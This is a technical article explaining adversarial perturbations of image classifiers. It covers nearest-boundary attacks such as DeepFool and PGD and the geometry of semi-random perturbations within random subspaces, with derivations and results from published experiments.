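# Random and orthogonal adversarial subspaces compared with nearest-boundary perturbations

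## Classifiers, decision boundaries and distance within a subspace

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a trained classifier give it a different, usually wrong, label. Researchers have studied these changes mostly in image classifiers, where the altered image can look identical to the original. They usually measure a classifier's robustness by finding the smallest change that alters the label of a given input. Some researchers instead restrict the change to a random subspace of the input space. Others collect many mutually perpendicular directions that each alter the label, and test how many also work on another model or image. These procedures can lead to very different conclusions about the same classifier, and comparing them requires some geometry.

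This work builds on *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), presented in 2014, which searched for the smallest perturbations that change the labels of images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. On two small networks, perturbations with an average size of 0.058 and 0.065 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, produced an error rate of 100%. That rate is expected, because the search continues until the label changes. But random noise of size 0.1, larger than both averages, produced no errors on either network. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) recounts the ten years of attacks, defences and attempted explanations that followed.

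### Inputs, scores and boundaries

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the format of the common CIFAR-10 benchmark, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. This list is a vector x, or a point in a space of d = 3,072 dimensions. A perturbation r is a vector with the same number of entries, and the perturbed image is x + r.

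The classifier computes one score per class for x and outputs the class with the highest score as the label. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top two classes tie, so the label changes when an input crosses it. For a linear classifier, whose scores are weighted sums of the coordinates plus a constant, the boundary between any two classes is flat. For a neural network, the boundary can be curved, and its curvature affects how distances in different directions relate to each other.

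### Length, direction and gradient

The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ2 norm, ‖r‖₂ = √(r₁² + … + r_d²), is straight-line length. The ℓ∞ norm, ‖r‖∞, is the largest absolute change to any one coordinate. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, motivate the ℓ∞ norm by the precision of digital images. An image with 8 bits per pixel discards anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not respond to a change that is smaller than that in every pixel.

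The two norms can rank perturbations differently. Shifting all 3,072 coordinates by 1/255 gives an ℓ∞ norm of about 0.004 and an ℓ2 norm of √3,072/255, or about 0.22. A perturbation with the same ℓ2 norm but only one nonzero coordinate has an ℓ∞ norm about 55 times larger. Unless another norm is named, "distance" means ℓ2 distance.

The dot product, w·r = w₁r₁ + … + w_d r_d, is the basic tool for comparing the directions of two vectors w and r. It equals the product of their ℓ2 lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The vectors are orthogonal (at right angles) when their dot product is zero.

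The gradient combines direction with sensitivity. Training a classifier means lowering a loss, a number that is high when the scores favour the wrong class. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇L, is a vector of d slopes, one for each coordinate of x, and for a small perturbation

L(x + r) ≈ L(x) + ∇L·r.

Of all perturbations with a given ℓ2 length, the one along the gradient raises this estimate most, while any perturbation orthogonal to the gradient leaves it unchanged. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the largest increase comes from moving every coordinate by ε in the direction that raises the estimate, which Goodfellow and colleagues call the fast gradient sign method. With more than two classes, the loss gradient may not point toward the nearest boundary because it depends on several competing classes at once.

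Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why tiny coordinated changes to an input can have a large effect. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of d coordinates, with weights of average magnitude a. Moving each coordinate by ε, with the sign of its weight, shifts the score by ε·a·d. If the signs are random instead, the contributions largely cancel. The expected shift is then zero, and for weights of equal magnitude the typical shift is only ε·a·√d. At d = 3,072, the coordinated perturbation therefore shifts the score about 55 times as far as a typical random one with the same L2 and L∞ norms.

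### The distance within a subspace

A subspace S of dimension m is the set of all combinations of m independent directions. It is a line through the origin when m = 1, a plane when m = 2, and the whole space when m = d. Projecting a vector w onto S splits it into a part inside S, written P_S w, and a remainder orthogonal to S. If u₁, …, u_m are mutually orthogonal directions of length 1 that span S, then

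‖P_S w‖₂² = (u₁·w)² + … + (u_m·w)².

The squared length of the projection is thus the sum of the squared components along the separate directions.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, supply the definition that puts the different measures on one footing. For an input x and a subspace S, they take the smallest perturbation in S that changes the label:

r*_S(x) = the r in S with the least ‖r‖₂ such that label(x + r) ≠ label(x).

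Its length, ‖r*_S(x)‖₂, is the distance within the subspace. They count a perturbation that lands exactly on the boundary as changing the label.

An example with three coordinates illustrates the definition. Let the current class lead its only rival by 10 points at x, and let the lead after a perturbation r be 10 − 3r₁ − 4r₂. The weight vector w = (3, 4, 0) has length 5, so if all coordinates may change, the boundary is 10/5 = 2 away, in the direction of w. If only the first coordinate may change, the distance is 10/3, or about 3.3. If only the second may change, it is 10/4 = 2.5. Changing only the third never changes the label, so the distance is infinite. Allowing the first and third to change together gives 3.3 again, because the third has no effect on the lead. In every case the distance is 10/‖P_S w‖₂, the initial lead divided by the length of w's projection onto the allowed subspace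 S. Fawzi and colleagues derive the same formula for linear classifiers in any number of dimensions, where w is the difference between the weight vectors of the two classes.

Enlarging a subspace cannot increase the distance to the decision boundary within it, because every perturbation available before is still available. The distance to the nearest boundary in the whole space is therefore a lower bound on the distance within any subspace. How far the distance within a subspace S exceeds this bound depends on how S is chosen.

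| Subspace S | What the distance within S measures |
|---|---|
| The whole input space (m = d) | Distance to the nearest decision boundary |
| A random line (m = 1) | Random noise needed to change the label |
| A random subspace of dimension m | Length of the semi-random perturbation |
| The line along one gradient-aligned direction | Perturbation needed along that direction |
| All directions orthogonal to the boundary directions already found | Length of the next perturbation in a repeated nearest-boundary search |
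| A subspace built from perturbations of many inputs | Nearness of the boundary inside a shared subspace |

Fawzi and colleagues call a perturbation "semi-random" when an attacker who knows the classifier looks for the shortest label-changing perturbation within a subspace chosen at random, without reference to the classifier or the input. When the subspace is one-dimensional (m = 1), the attacker can choose only how far to go and whether to go forwards or backwards. Some studies test a direction one way only, which matters when comparing results. For instance, the gradient-aligned directions in the table all have the same positive component along the loss gradient, and the backward half of each line is of no interest.

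Many experiments fix a budget ε, the largest perturbation length allowed, and report a success rate instead of a distance. For an input that the classifier labels correctly, a perfect attack confined to S succeeds exactly when the distance within S is at most ε. Real attacks on neural networks usually find a perturbation that works without proving that no shorter one exists, so the measured distances are upper limits on the true distances, and the measured success rates are lower limits on what a perfect attack would achieve.

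### Why random directions are nearly orthogonal

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly orthogonal. This is true regardless of the classifier, and it explains much of the difference between random and chosen perturbations. Only the directions' position relative to each other matters, so we can rotate the space until one of them lies along the first coordinate axis. The cosine of the angle between them is then the first coordinate of the other direction, a random vector of length 1. In d dimensions, the squares of this vector's coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each has the same average, which must be 1/d. The typical cosine, measured as a root mean square, is therefore 1/√d. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) make this argument in their textbook *Mathematics of Data Science*.

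The cosine of the angle between two random directions in d dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d. For d = 3, this is 0.58, which corresponds to an angle of about 55 degrees. For d = 3,072, it is about 0.018, which corresponds to 89 degrees. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives the full distribution. The probability density of an angle θ is proportional to (sin θ)^(d−2), which concentrates around 90 degrees as d grows. The deviation from 90 degrees approaches a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1/√(d−2) radians. At d = 3,072, this is about one degree, so about 95% of random pairs meet at between 88 and 92 degrees.

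The argument also holds if one of the two vectors is fixed, such as the direction from an image to its nearest boundary, and only the other is random. A random step typically moves only about 1.8% of its length towards or away from that boundary and is almost entirely sideways. A random subspace of higher dimension contains more of the fixed direction. Bandeira and colleagues state that projecting a random vector onto k coordinates keeps about k/d of its squared length. Likewise, projecting any fixed vector onto a random m-dimensional subspace keeps about m/d of its squared length. For flat boundaries this gives the √(d/m) law, which states that the distance to the boundary within a random subspace is about √(d/m) times the distance to the nearest boundary.

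Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on MNIST digits with random noise added, then attacked them with the fast gradient sign method. The error rates were 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise, compared with 89.4% for a similar network trained without noise. Training on the attack's perturbations reduced the error to 17.9%. Random noise had evidently exposed the networks to very little perturbation in the direction of the attack.

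A space of d dimensions has room for at most d exactly orthogonal directions, but for vastly more that are nearly orthogonal. Cai and colleagues prove that all the pairwise angles among n random directions approach 90 degrees together as the dimension grows, provided that the logarithm of n grows more slowly than the dimension. By their formula, the closest pair among a million random directions in 3,072 dimensions should be roughly 83 degrees apart. If nearly orthogonal directions count as different, a tally of adversarial directions could therefore far exceed the number of dimensions, which is a good reason for studies that count them to require exact orthogonality.

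### Nearness, number and sharing

Three questions about a classifier are easy to confuse: how near the decision boundary is to an input, in how many directions it is near, and whether those directions are the same for other inputs or other models.

The distance from an input to the nearest decision boundary does not determine how many directions reach a boundary within a given length. Two inputs can both be at distance 1 from the nearest boundary, one beside a single flat boundary and the other at the centre of a ball-shaped region of radius 1. Every direction from the centre of the ball reaches the boundary at length 1. Most lines through the other input must extend much further to cross the flat boundary, and those parallel to it never do. Counting directions also requires a length limit, because almost any line would cross the flat boundary if extended far enough.

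In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) find that boundary distances grow slowly and smoothly as the subspace gets larger, and conclude that boundaries lie close to inputs "within large, continuous subspaces". The smallest distance to a boundary cannot increase as a subspace grows, so the growth they report is presumably in the distances along the added directions. If so, boundaries lie close to inputs in many directions besides the nearest one, at least in the networks they examined.

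Adversarial directions can be shared across models or across inputs. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) distinguish these in their survey, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*. Examples transfer when they also fool models other than the one they were made for, while a universal attack uses a single perturbation on all or most inputs. Being close to a decision boundary implies neither. For example, two inputs may each lie at distance 1 from a different flat boundary, with their shortest paths to those boundaries at right angles. Moving both inputs along the first one's path then changes the first one's label but brings the second no closer to its boundary. An input can also have hundreds of adversarial directions that it shares with no other input.

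If short semi-random perturbations change the label across many randomly drawn subspaces, that is evidence that label-changing perturbations are not confined to a few special directions. It does not show that one perturbation works across inputs or models, because the attacker computes a new perturbation inside the subspace for each input and each model, and may find a different one every time. Even if one random subspace contained short label-changing perturbations for a thousand images, that alone would not show that any single direction worked on two of them.

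## Distance to the nearest decision boundary

An attacker who may change the input in any way searches the whole input space. Researchers can compute the length of the shortest label-changing perturbation directly from a linear classifier's scores and weights. For a neural network, they have to search for that perturbation, so their estimates of its length depend on how well they search.

### The formula for a linear classifier

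A linear classifier gives class k the score f_k(x) = w_k·x + b_k, where w_k is a weight vector and b_k a constant. Suppose it labels x as class c. Class k trails by the gap f_c(x) − f_k(x), and a perturbation r narrows this gap by (w_k − w_c)·r. The two classes tie when

(w_k − w_c)·r = f_c(x) − f_k(x).

For a given length of r, the left side is largest when r points along w_k − w_c, and it then equals ‖w_k − w_c‖₂ ‖r‖₂. The shortest perturbation that produces a tie with class k therefore has a length equal to the gap divided by ‖w_k − w_c‖₂. The nearest boundary belongs to whichever rival class gives the smallest result:

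distance = minimum over k ≠ c of (f_c(x) − f_k(x)) / ‖w_k − w_c‖₂.

Suppose a classifier labels an image "cat", with "dog" 2 points behind and "fox" 3 points behind. The difference between the cat weights and the other class's weights has norm 1 for dog and 3 for fox, so the dog boundary is 2/1 = 2 away and the fox boundary is 3/3 = 1 away. Fox is nearer despite its lower score because a step directly towards its boundary closes the gap three times as fast as the same step towards dog's. An attack that only pushed towards dog, the second-highest-scoring class, would return a distance of 2, twice the correct value.

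Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard derive this formula in *DeepFool* (2015), which introduced the attack of the same name. They describe the set of inputs with the current label as a polyhedron, a region with flat faces, and the formula gives the distance from the input to the closest face. They also extend the formula to other norms. For the ℓ∞ norm, they divide the gap by the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w_k − w_c, since every coordinate can move by the full amount at once.

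Changing the norm can change which class is nearest. Suppose the dog weight difference has 100 entries of 0.1, and the fox weight difference has a single nonzero entry of 3. Their ℓ2 norms are still 1 and 3, so fox is nearer in ℓ2. In ℓ∞, dog is nearer because it is 2/10 = 0.2 away, while fox is still 1 away.

The formula ignores the limits on pixel values. If the nearest boundary point needs a pixel brighter than white, that point is not a valid image, and the nearest valid boundary point is farther away.

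### DeepFool

The boundaries of a neural network curve, so no such formula applies. DeepFool treats them as flat near the current point, applies the linear formula, moves, and tries again:

1. At the current point, which is x at the start, compute every class's score and the gradient of that score.
2. For each rival class, divide its score gap by the norm of the difference between its gradient and that of the original class.
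3. Take the class with the smallest result and step that far towards its estimated boundary.
4. If the label has not changed, return to the first step. If it has, add up all the steps taken.

The iterates can settle exactly on the boundary without crossing it, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02 to push the input across. In their experiments, the loop usually needed fewer than three iterations.

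"DeepFool: A Simple and Accurate Method to Fool Deep Neural Networks" reports each perturbation's length as a fraction of the image's own length, averaged over the test images. For a CIFAR-10 network called Network in Network, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.023 and took 1.1 seconds per image to compute on a laptop. The search method of Szegedy and colleagues averaged 0.024 and took over 50 seconds per image, while the fast gradient sign method averaged 0.12. For GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, DeepFool's average was only 0.0019.

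Some of the fast gradient sign method's disadvantage comes from how the comparison was set up. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a single step size for all images, the smallest that misclassified 90% of them, so many images were changed more than necessary. The method is also designed for the ℓ∞ norm. When they measured both attacks in that norm, its perturbations for the same CIFAR-10 network were three times as large as DeepFool's, rather than five times as large.

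The choice of attack also affected what they concluded about training. They trained the network further on fast gradient sign examples and tracked its robustness with both methods. The fast gradient sign method exaggerated the effect of training and missed a loss of robustness after the first round, which DeepFool detected.

DeepFool can overestimate the distance to the boundary even with one coordinate. Suppose the current class's score exceeds its only rival's by 4 − t², and the input is at t = 1. The gap there is 3 and shrinks at a rate of 2 as t increases, so DeepFool steps 3/2 = 1.5, to t = 2.5. The label has changed at that point, so the search stops, but the boundary is at t = 2, only 1 away from the input.

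When the input has more than one coordinate, DeepFool's perturbation can also point in the wrong direction. The shortest path to a smooth boundary meets it at a right angle, but DeepFool computes each step from the latest point and never checks that the total perturbation does so. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the method is greedy and may not reach the optimum. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) describes existing ℓ2 methods as either needing a lot of computation or not being very accurate, and generalises DeepFool to reduce computation and improve accuracy.

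### Minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks

DeepFool is a minimum-norm attack, which tries to find the shortest perturbation that changes the label. A fixed-budget attack tries to make the classifier as wrong as possible with a perturbation no longer than ε. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) uses this division to organise its comparison of gradient-based attacks.

The best-known fixed-budget attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), due to Madry and colleagues. For a set number of iterations, it takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, then projects the result back into the allowed region if the step has left it. Projecting means shrinking the perturbation to length ε under an ℓ2 budget, or clipping each coordinate's change to between −ε and ε under an ℓ∞ budget. The fast gradient sign method is PGD with a single ℓ∞ step of size ε, starting from the input itself.

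PGD's objective does not make it stop at the boundary. With a budget of 1.5, an attack on the cat image above could use all of it and end well inside the fox region. Its success would show only that the boundary is at most 1.5 away.

The distances from a minimum-norm attack give the success rate at every budget, but a fixed-budget attack has to be run repeatedly to find a distance. Cinà and colleagues double the budget after a failure and halve it after a success until they have one budget that fails and one that succeeds, then bisect the interval between them.

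Models ranked by success rate at one budget can also rank differently at another, because one model can hold up better against small perturbations and another against large ones. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that tests one budget at a time. As they varied the ℓ2 budget, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places.

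### Upper and lower bounds

A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the distance, because a shorter perturbation may exist. More computation can lower the bound but cannot show that the bound equals the true distance. A failed attack gives no bound, because it may have missed a label-changing perturbation.

A lower bound on the distance to the nearest boundary requires a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation below some length changes the label. One way to build a certificate is to bound how fast the gap between the predicted class's score and each other class's score can shrink. If every gap is at least g at the input, and none can shrink by more than K per unit of distance within radius R of the input, then the label cannot change within a distance of g/K or R, whichever is smaller.

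In the one-coordinate example, the lead is 3 at t = 1. Within a distance R of that point, the magnitude of its slope is at most 2(1 + R), so the lead stays positive as long as 2(1 + R)R < 3, which holds up to R ≈ 0.82. The certificate therefore gives a lower bound of about 0.82 on the distance to the boundary, and DeepFool's perturbation gives an upper bound of 1.5. The true distance is 1.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the Lipschitz constant K is the norm of the difference between the two weight vectors, so the certificate and the best attack give the same distance. In a deep network, the provable upper bound on the slope is usually much larger than the slopes that occur, so the certified distance can be much smaller than the true one.

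### How far current estimates differ

Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks on the same models, allowing each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Because they didn't know the true distances, their reference for each image was the shortest perturbation that any attack found.

They then score each attack by its "optimality". For a given model, they plot the share of images still classified correctly against the budget, and compare the area under the attack's curve with the area under the reference curve. An attack scores 100% if it matches the reference on every image, and 0% if it changes no labels within the largest budget the reference needs. Because the score compares areas, 50% does not mean that the attack's perturbations are twice as long as the reference's.

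The table gives Cinà and colleagues' ℓ2 scores on five CIFAR-10 models for DeepFool and two stronger attacks, decoupled direction and norm (DDN) and Auto-PGD (APGD). DDN is a minimum-norm attack. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, and Cinà and colleagues combined it with their search over budgets.

| Model | DeepFool | DDN | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.2% | 98.0% | 97.9% |
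| Certified defence | 57.6% | 88.7% | 81.1% |
| Adversarial training for unseen attacks | 27.1% | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Defence that obfuscates gradients | 0.9% | 83.2% | 92.8% |
| Adversarial training with data augmentation | 50.0% | 96.6% | 96.0% |
| Average | 40.6% | 92.9% | 92.9% |

DeepFool is faster than DDN here but estimates distances less accurately, because it stops at the first label change and doesn't try to shorten the perturbation. On the undefended model, it used about 80 forward and 80 backward passes per image, compared with about 1,000 of each for DDN. The tie between DDN and APGD shows that a fixed-budget attack with a good search over budgets can estimate distances as well as a minimum-norm attack.

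Implementation matters as much as the choice of attack. On ImageNet models, one software library's version of APGD scored 95.9% under the ℓ2 norm, while the original code scored 36.2%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the two implementations used different loss functions by default.

Scionis and colleagues run several minimum-norm attacks on each image and keep the shortest perturbation found. One of these attacks is their own modification of APGD, which changes the perturbation budget during the run. The budget starts from a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, much like DeepFool's first step. After each success it shrinks towards the size of the best perturbation so far, and after each failure it grows.

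They tested combinations of attacks, using 4,000 to 12,000 passes per image, on 30 models trained to resist attacks, 13 of which they had not used to choose the attacks. On those 13, at AutoAttack's standard ℓ2 budgets, the largest combination left on average 1.5 percentage points fewer images correctly classified than AutoAttack. The difference was largest on an ImageNet model, where AutoAttack left 20.3% of images correctly classified and the combination left 15.5%. In ℓ∞, AutoAttack left on average 0.2 points fewer images correctly classified than the combination.

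Strong current methods agree closely on most of these models. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the combined attacks follow gradients and could fail in the same way. Scionis and colleagues say their method does not faithfully evaluate defences that obfuscate gradients.

### When gradients mislead the search

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) defines gradient masking as the situation in which a network's gradients are not useful for finding adversarial examples. Gradient masking can mislead DeepFool because DeepFool computes its step by dividing the score gap by the size of a gradient. If the smooth lead in the one-coordinate example were replaced with a staircase that also descends to zero at t = 2, and each tread sloped by only 0.01, DeepFool's first step would be 3/0.01 = 300. The boundary would still be 1 away, and an attack that tried nearby values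 of t would find it.

The row for the gradient-obfuscating defence shows the same problem in a real network. Without a perturbation budget, DeepFool changed the label of every image, a success rate of 100%. But its optimality was 0.9%, which means that for most correctly classified images its perturbation was about as long as the longest one in the reference, or longer. Someone who ran only DeepFool would have concluded that this network was extremely robust.

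This has misled researchers before. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which new attacks could circumvent. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) lists the forms of obfuscation: functions with no usable gradient, gradients that vary at random, and gradients that vanish or explode. It also identifies imbalanced gradients, which it distinguishes from obfuscation, as a subtler cause of overestimated robustness.

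Gradients can vanish even when a network has no defence against attacks. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026), which uses attacks to find upper bounds on distances to the boundary, reports that the loss gradient became vanishingly small in networks trained long past their best test loss. This happened increasingly often at points far from the boundary, and many of the gradients were exactly zero. A likely reason is that the loss rounds to zero when a network assigns its answer a probability close to 1. DeepFool avoids this failure because it uses the gradients of the scores instead of the loss.

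All of these failures raise the estimated distance and make a network look more robust than it is. They also distort comparisons with random subspaces, because overestimating the nearest distance makes the ratio of the random-subspace distance to the nearest distance too small.

### One length and one direction

For each input, a perfect search for the nearest decision boundary finds one distance and, barring ties, one direction. Both depend on the norm used to measure distance. In tests by Scionis and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 model that ranked first of 20 in ℓ∞ across all budgets ranked 16th in ℓ2.

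The distance to the nearest boundary does not determine how wide the label-changing region is. Suppose that distance is 1 and the budget is 2. If the boundary is flat, every direction within 60 degrees of the direction to the nearest boundary point changes the label within the budget. If the region beyond the boundary is a thin needle pointing at the input, a deflection of a fraction of a degree may miss it. Even the 60-degree cone contains almost no random directions when d = 3,072, because they are nearly perpendicular to its axis.

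The measure also doesn't show how many other directions lead to a nearby boundary, or whether the nearest direction works on other models or images. Researchers can count the directions with nearby boundaries by repeating the search and excluding each direction already found. In the networks that Paiton and colleagues examined, boundary distances grew most over the first few dimensions.

These omissions may not matter for security. An attacker who knows the model and can change every pixel needs only one weak direction, so additional weak directions don't make the classifier more exposed to that attacker. A certified lower bound on the nearest distance also applies to every more restricted attack in the same norm, including attacks confined to a random subspace and attacks that use one perturbation for many images.

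Robustness to random noise does not guarantee robustness to chosen perturbations. If an input has 3,072 dimensions and lies 0.1 from a flat decision boundary, the classifier withstands almost any random perturbation of length 1 but fails against one a tenth as long that points straight at the boundary.

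## Distance to the boundary within a random subspace

An attacker confined to a random subspace has less choice of perturbation than one who can change the whole input, but more than random noise allows. Fawzi and colleagues work out how the distance to the boundary changes between these extremes. They prove the √(d/m) law for linear classifiers, extend it to boundaries with little curvature, and test it on four image networks.

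### The proof for a flat boundary

For a linear classifier with two classes, the distance within a subspace S is the current class's lead divided by ‖P_S w‖₂, and the nearest distance is the same lead divided by ‖w‖₂. The lead cancels when we divide one by the other:

(distance within S) / (nearest distance) = ‖w‖₂ / ‖P_S w‖₂.

The ratio therefore depends only on how much of w lies in S. Rotating the space turns S into the span of the first m coordinate axes and w into a vector with a random direction. Each squared coordinate of this vector averages 1/d of its squared length, so the projection of w onto S has about m/d of the squared length of w, or √(m/d) of its length. The distance to the boundary within S is then about √(d/m) times the shortest distance in the full space.

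How close a typical subspace comes to this average depends on m. In high dimensions, the coordinates of a random vector of length 1 are almost independent normal variables with variance 1/d. When m is much smaller than d, the sum of m of their squares has a standard deviation of about √(2/m) times its mean. For large m, the distance within S therefore varies by about 1/√(2m) of its value from one subspace to another. The variation is considerable at m = 10 but less than 2% at m = 1,505.

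Many ImageNet networks take images of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 150,528. The factor √(d/m) is then about 388 for a random direction and 123 for a random ten-dimensional subspace. For a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions it is 10, so an attacker confined to that subspace needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the shortest one. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that a classifier with a nearby flat boundary is vulnerable even to noise that is "overwhelmingly random and only mildly adversarial".

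*Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks* (Moosavi Dezfooli, 2019) estimates that random noise needs a length of about 20,000 to change the label of most ImageNet images, with brightness measured from 0 to 255. Noise of this length typically changes each colour value by 52 levels, which is easy to see. By the same law, the nearest-boundary perturbation changes a typical value by about 0.13 levels, and a semi-random perturbation with m = d/100 changes it by about 1.3 levels.

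*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had distinguished robustness to random noise from robustness to adversarial perturbations in linear and quadratic classifiers. The 2016 result covers subspaces of every dimension between these two cases.

### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Fawzi and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives limits on the chance variation for a linear classifier with L classes. Let r* be the nearest-boundary perturbation. For any δ > 0, with a probability above 1 − 2(L + 1)δ,

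√ζ₁ · √(d/m) · ‖r*‖₂ ≤ ‖r*_S‖₂ ≤ √ζ₂ · √(d/m) · ‖r*‖₂,

where

ζ₁ = 1 / (1 + 2√(ln(1/δ)/m) + 2 ln(1/δ)/m)

ζ₂ = 1 / max(δ^(2/m)/e, 1 − √(2(1 − δ^(2/m)))).

Both constants approach 1 as m grows, and neither depends on d.

The number of classes matters because the boundary with any rival class could be unusually close within some random subspaces. The lower limit on the distance therefore has to hold for every rival class, and the theorem adds up the probabilities of failure. The upper limit only has to hold for the class with the nearest boundary, since reaching that class is enough to change the label.

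Fawzi and colleagues plot the constants for δ = 0.05, where both lie between 0.8 and 1.3 once m reaches 250. But for ten classes, δ = 0.05 gives a probability of 1 − 2 × 11 × 0.05 = −0.1, which guarantees nothing. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, 95% confidence requires a δ of about 0.000025. The theorem then gives these limits for d = 150,528:

| Subspace dimension m | √(d/m) | Limits on the ratio to the nearest distance |
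|---|---|---|
| 1 | 388 | 72 to 26 million |
| 10 | 123 | 54 to 584 |
| 1,505 (d/100) | 10 | 9.2 to 11.0 |

The guarantee is tight for a subspace with 1% of the dimensions and almost useless for a single random direction.

The bounds at m = 1 are wide partly because the ratio really does vary between random lines. For a linear classifier with two classes, the ratio is √d/|z|, where z is approximately a standard normal variable. Its median is 1.48√d, or 575 at this d, and the middle 95% of random lines have ratios between 173 and 12,400. Theorem 1 gives a range of 100 to 77,000 for two classes at the same confidence, so its upper limit is about six times too high.

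The mean ratio at m = 1 is infinite in this two-class model. The share of random lines along which the boundary is more than t√d times the nearest distance away is about 0.8/t for large t, which falls too slowly for the mean to converge. A few lines almost parallel to the boundary would dominate any sample average, and the average would tend to rise as the sample grew. The median is therefore a better summary for tests of single random directions. The mean is finite for m ≥ 2. It can also be finite at m = 1 when there are several rival classes, because a line nearly parallel to one boundary will usually cross another first.

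### How much the boundary may curve

To extend the law to neural networks, Fawzi and colleagues need a measure of curvature. They take two classes i and j, ignore the others, and consider the boundary where the scores of i and j tie. At each point on this boundary, they fit the largest ball that touches the boundary there and lies entirely on i's side. They do the same on j's side and keep the smaller radius. The smallest such radius over the whole boundary is q, and the curvature is κ = 1/q.

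A flat boundary has room for balls of any size, so its curvature κ is 0. A sphere of radius R has curvature 1/R. Two parallel flat sheets 2 units apart have curvature 1, since no ball with a radius above 1 fits between them. κ therefore depends on the spacing between parts of the boundary as well as on how sharply it bends. The tightest spot anywhere on the boundary determines κ, even if it is far from the input.

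How small κ has to be depends on r and m/d. If the nearest boundary is r away, a semi-random perturbation moves about r towards it and about r√(d/m) sideways. Over a sideways distance s, a boundary with curvature κ bends away from its tangent plane by about κs²/2, which here is κr²d/(2m). This deviation is small compared with r only if κr is small compared with m/d. Smaller subspaces require flatter boundaries because the perturbation travels farther before it crosses.

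Theorem 2 makes this precise. Let r^k be the shortest perturbation that produces a tie with rival class k. The theorem requires

κ‖r^k‖₂ ≤ (0.2/ζ₂) · (m/d).

Define t = κ‖r^k‖₂ζ₂d/m, which is then at most 0.2. With a probability above 1 − 4δ, the ratio of the distance within S to the nearest distance, for this pair of classes, lies between

(1 − 0.625t)√ζ₁√(d/m) and (1 + 2.25t)√ζ₂√(d/m).

Curvature therefore lowers the lower limit by at most 12.5% and raises the upper limit by at most 45%.

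At m = d/100, the product of the curvature and the nearest distance must stay below about 0.002, so the tightest bend must have a radius at least 500 times the nearest distance. This requirement is less conservative than it looks, because a typical subspace of this size would miss the rival class if that class occupied only a ball with a radius below about 200 times the nearest distance.

The condition is far stricter for random noise, because ζ₂ is enormous at m = 1. With two classes, 95% confidence and d = 150,528, the radius would have to be 13 billion times the distance to the nearest boundary. The theorem is therefore of no practical use for single random directions in a neural network.

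Fawzi and colleagues restrict the condition to pairwise boundaries because the overall decision boundary can have corners where three classes meet, even if the classifier is linear, and its curvature at those corners is infinite. The law still holds because the attacker only needs to cross the nearest of several flat boundaries, and the proof treats each of them separately.

They also exclude rival classes whose boundaries are far away. If a rival's region is farther from the input than the attacker must move within S to reach another class, that rival cannot affect the distance within S, however curved its boundary is. For the remaining classes together, their corollary shows that the ratio of the distance within S to the nearest distance lies between 0.875√ζ₁ √(d/m) and 1.45√ζ₂ √(d/m), with a probability above 1 − 4(L + 2)δ. With 1,000 classes, 95% confidence and m = d/100, the distance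 within S is between 8.0 and 15.9 times the nearest distance.

### The experiment on four networks

Fawzi and colleagues tested the law on two large ImageNet networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, and on LeNet, a small early convolutional network that they trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each network and each value of m/d, they used 1,000 random samples, with a new random subspace for each sample. They divided the distance to the boundary within the subspace by the shortest distance to the boundary in any direction, then multiplied by √(m/d), so the law predicts a value of 1.

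The table gives the mean and standard deviation of this normalised ratio. The last row gives the values expected from chance alone at m = d/100, with two classes and an exactly flat boundary.

| m/d | LeNet (MNIST) | LeNet (CIFAR-10) | VGG-F (ImageNet) | VGG-19 (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.01 |
| 1/16 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.02 ± 0.03 |
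| 1/36 | 1.03 ± 0.20 | 1.04 ± 0.10 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 1.02 ± 0.05 |
| 1/64 | 1.01 ± 0.26 | 1.06 ± 0.14 | 1.03 ± 0.05 | 1.03 ± 0.06 |
| 1/100 | 1.05 ± 0.34 | 1.10 ± 0.19 | 1.04 ± 0.06 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |
| 1/100, flat boundary | 1.11 ± 0.33 | 1.02 ± 0.13 | 1.00 ± 0.02 | 1.00 ± 0.02 |

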